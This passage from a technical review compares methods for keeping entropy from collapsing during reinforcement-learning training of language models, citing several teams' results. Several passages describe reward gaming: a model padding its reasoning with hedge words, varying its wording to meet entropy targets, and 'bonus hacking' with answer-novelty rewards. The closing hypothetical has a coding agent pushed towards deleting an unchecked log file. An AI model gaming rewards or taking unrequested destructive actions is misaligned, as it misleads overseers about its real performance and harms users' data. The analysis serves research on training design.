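Cui and colleagues tried four weights for the entropy bonus. At 0.0001 and 0.001 the bonus hardly affected entropy, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. A weight of 0.005 held entropy steady, but the model scored no better than it did with the other weights. They also tried a KL penalty towards the starting model, which kept entropy stable but lowered the score.

An entropy bonus weight that is right for one dataset can be wrong for another. The Mistral team trained models with 3 billion parameters on mathematics alone and on mathematics plus code, using the same entropy bonus. Entropy fell despite the bonus on mathematics alone, but rose out of control on the mixture. *Magistral* reports that loosening a limit in the update worked better in both cases, keeping entropy up on mathematics and bringing it down on the mixture.

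*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar problem with a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Without an entropy bonus, the agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, its attempts became more alike, and it stopped improving. A large bonus made its output incoherent. With a smaller bonus, the paper says in one place that entropy collapsed again and in another that it still exploded, but more slowly.

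These results come from one practitioner's runs on one small model, and some of the scores are unreliable. The best version correctly answered 66.7 per cent of about 36 questions that Verma took from one collection. Two later tests with 500 questions gave 55.6 and 44.0 per cent. But the entropy figures don't depend on those tests, and the failures match what the larger teams saw.

An entropy bonus with a fixed weight can keep entropy steady, as Cui and colleagues found, so Verma's conclusion that no setting is stable is too general. But Verma's explanation, that the weight is fixed while the pressure towards collapse changes during training, fits two other results. Jin and colleagues succeeded with an adjustable weight, and Shen saw a fixed weight work for about 200 steps before entropy began to swing wildly.

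### Changing the update instead

Clip-Higher, which the Mistral team used, lets the probability of rare tokens rise faster without rewarding randomness. PPO and GRPO normally stop reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20 per cent since the answers were sampled. A token at 90 per cent can never reach that limit, but a token at 1 per cent reaches it at 1.2 per cent. If the rarer token succeeds in ten batches in a row, it can rise to about 6 per cent. Clip-Higher raises the limit to 28 per cent, which lets the same token reach nearly 12 per cent. Rare tokens gain from this only if they appear in answers with positive advantages.

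Jin and colleagues found that Clip-Higher prevented entropy collapse and even raised entropy. The Mistral team adjusted its upper clipping limit between 26 and 28 per cent during training to keep entropy stable. Cui and colleagues saw early gains from Clip-Higher, followed by instability and falling scores. Verma found that it only delayed the collapse.

Shen keeps the bonus but restricts it to plausible tokens. His method, AEnt, takes the model's most likely tokens at each point, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and rewards the entropy of that smaller distribution. Moving probability to the 100,000 irrelevant tokens then adds nothing to the bonus. The algorithm also adjusts the bonus's weight to keep entropy within a chosen range. In the test with 100,000 actions, the method helped even when five or fewer were optimal, and Shen reports consistent gains on mathematics. The method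 assumes that the starting model already ranks useful tokens highly. It also rewards uncertainty between two plausible words whether or not the choice matters.

Cui and colleagues instead limit the updates that reduce entropy most. At the first step of one run, the top 0.02 per cent of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Clip-Cov skips the update for a few of the tokens with very high covariance. KL-Cov penalises changes to the probabilities of the highest-ranking ones. Both methods slow the reinforcement of choices that the model already makes confidently, without paying it to be unsure. Cui and colleagues report good results, but Hu and colleagues retrained a model with both methods and found them worse than plain GRPO. The figures are average scores in per cent:

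| Training | Cui and colleagues, 7B | Cui and colleagues, 32B | Hu and colleagues, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 41.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 39.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 39.3 |

Both teams started from Qwen2.5-7B and used the same collection of training problems, but their tests and answer-length limits differed, so only comparisons within a column are fair. The case for these methods is stronger with the 32-billion-parameter model, where the reported gains are larger and Hu and colleagues have no competing result. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that such methods can hold back exactly the tokens that are informative for exploration.

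Verma's agent did best with Clip-Cov. Its entropy oscillated less and less, then drifted from about 0.73 towards 0.64. But in a later run with the same method, the agent's responses became too short, so stable entropy didn't prevent every kind of collapse.

### Rewarding hesitation

*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy-based term to the advantage, so that training reinforces tokens the model writes when it is uncertain. In the paper's experiments, entropy was higher at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", and where the model checks or corrects itself. Rare solutions also tended to have higher entropy.

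According to Liu and colleagues, this method encourages longer chains of reasoning. That may be useful, but the correlation doesn't show that uncertainty causes good reasoning. A model could write "however" more often, or announce a check and then repeat the previous line, without examining anything. The reward for a correct answer discourages this only if the extra text leads to mistakes. If a model can write 8,000 tokens, wasting a few hundred may not lower its score.

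Liu and colleagues use the entropy of whole responses to adjust advantages. They work in a harder setting, where the model has no correct answers to learn from and treats its own most common answer as correct. Early in training, that answer is often wrong, and the model can quickly become overconfident in it. The adjustment raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 3.0 percentage points.

### Rewarding new answers

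Song and colleagues apply exploration rewards to final answers. They found that the starting models gave fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average, even with many attempts, so a program can simply count them. If the model has already given answer a to problem x a total of N(x, a) times, it receives a bonus proportional to

min{1, 1/√N(x, a)}

The bonus for a final answer falls from 1 to 0.5 after the answer has appeared four times, and to 0.1 after a hundred. A model could earn a larger bonus by repeating its usual reasoning and writing a different number at the end. To prevent what they call "bonus hacking", Song and colleagues leave the final answer out of the policy update, so training changes only the reasoning before it. This is a precaution, not evidence that a model had exploited the bonus this way. It also doesn't guarantee good reasoning, since a careless argument can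 lead to a new wrong answer.

With this bonus, the models solved more of their training problems, but their test scores didn't improve consistently. Song and colleagues suspect that returning to wrong answers hurts performance on new problems. Repeating an answer that a checker has rejected reveals nothing new about that problem, but a wrong answer that has appeared four times still earns half the bonus.

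They then subtracted a constant of 0.5, so that an answer earned a positive bonus the first three times and a negative one after the fourth. This created another bad incentive when every answer in a group was correct, because the advantages were then zero and only the bonus remained. A correct answer that had appeared a hundred times would get a bonus of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, which would train the model to stop giving it. Song and colleagues fixed this by switching off the bonus for such groups.

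A different version penalises answers that repeat within the same group. It is meant to make the finished model's attempts more varied, whereas counting over the whole of training is meant to help the model find more solutions as it trains. The corrected counting method and the group method both beat GRPO on nearly all measures, averaged over three runs.

Hu and colleagues try to vary the reasoning itself. In half of the attempts, their method, Info-GRPO, adds a line to the prompt telling the model that it is using a numbered random seed, for example from 1 to 10. Training rewards low entropy when the prompt includes a seed and, at half the weight, high entropy when it doesn't. Each seed is meant to lead to its own confident line of reasoning. Average scores were 0.2 points higher than with GRPO for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.9 to 4.0 points higher for three other models.

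Hu and colleagues report that the seeds steered the output and produced recognisably different patterns of reasoning. But the training formula never compares the answers from different seeds, so a model could give the same confident answer for every seed and still receive the reward for low entropy. Even a formula that required the answers to differ could be satisfied by ten answers that open with different phrases and then give the same proof.

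### Variation that nobody wanted

A model that writes "so" half the time and "thus" the other half gains 0.69 nats of entropy, the same as it would gain by choosing evenly between two first steps that lead to different proofs. It can therefore meet an entropy target by varying its wording while using the same method every time.

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes a related case in an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Higher. Early in training, the model's high-entropy tokens included words such as "wait" and "perhaps". Between steps 80 and 200, they narrowed to words such as "so" and "let", which belong to rigid templates. The paper links this narrowing to an entropy explosion. The change in wording suggests that useful variety shrank while entropy was high, but the words alone don't show how many different methods the model was trying.

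The style of a prompt also affects entropy. The Mistral team tells its model to be as casual and as long as it wants while thinking. They found that this raised entropy and credit it with improving exploration. Casual writing may well help a model try more ideas, but it also allows more ways to word the same idea, and an entropy measurement combines the two.

The problem is more serious when a checker doesn't measure something that people care about. Suppose a coding agent is rewarded for passing a set of tests, and it passes them whether or not it deletes a log file. If the starting model almost never deletes the file, a KL penalty helps keep it that way. An entropy bonus pushes the agent towards deleting the file half the time, because the reward is the same either way. Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens helps only if deletion isn't already among them. A novelty reward for final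 answers would neither directly encourage the deletion nor discourage it.
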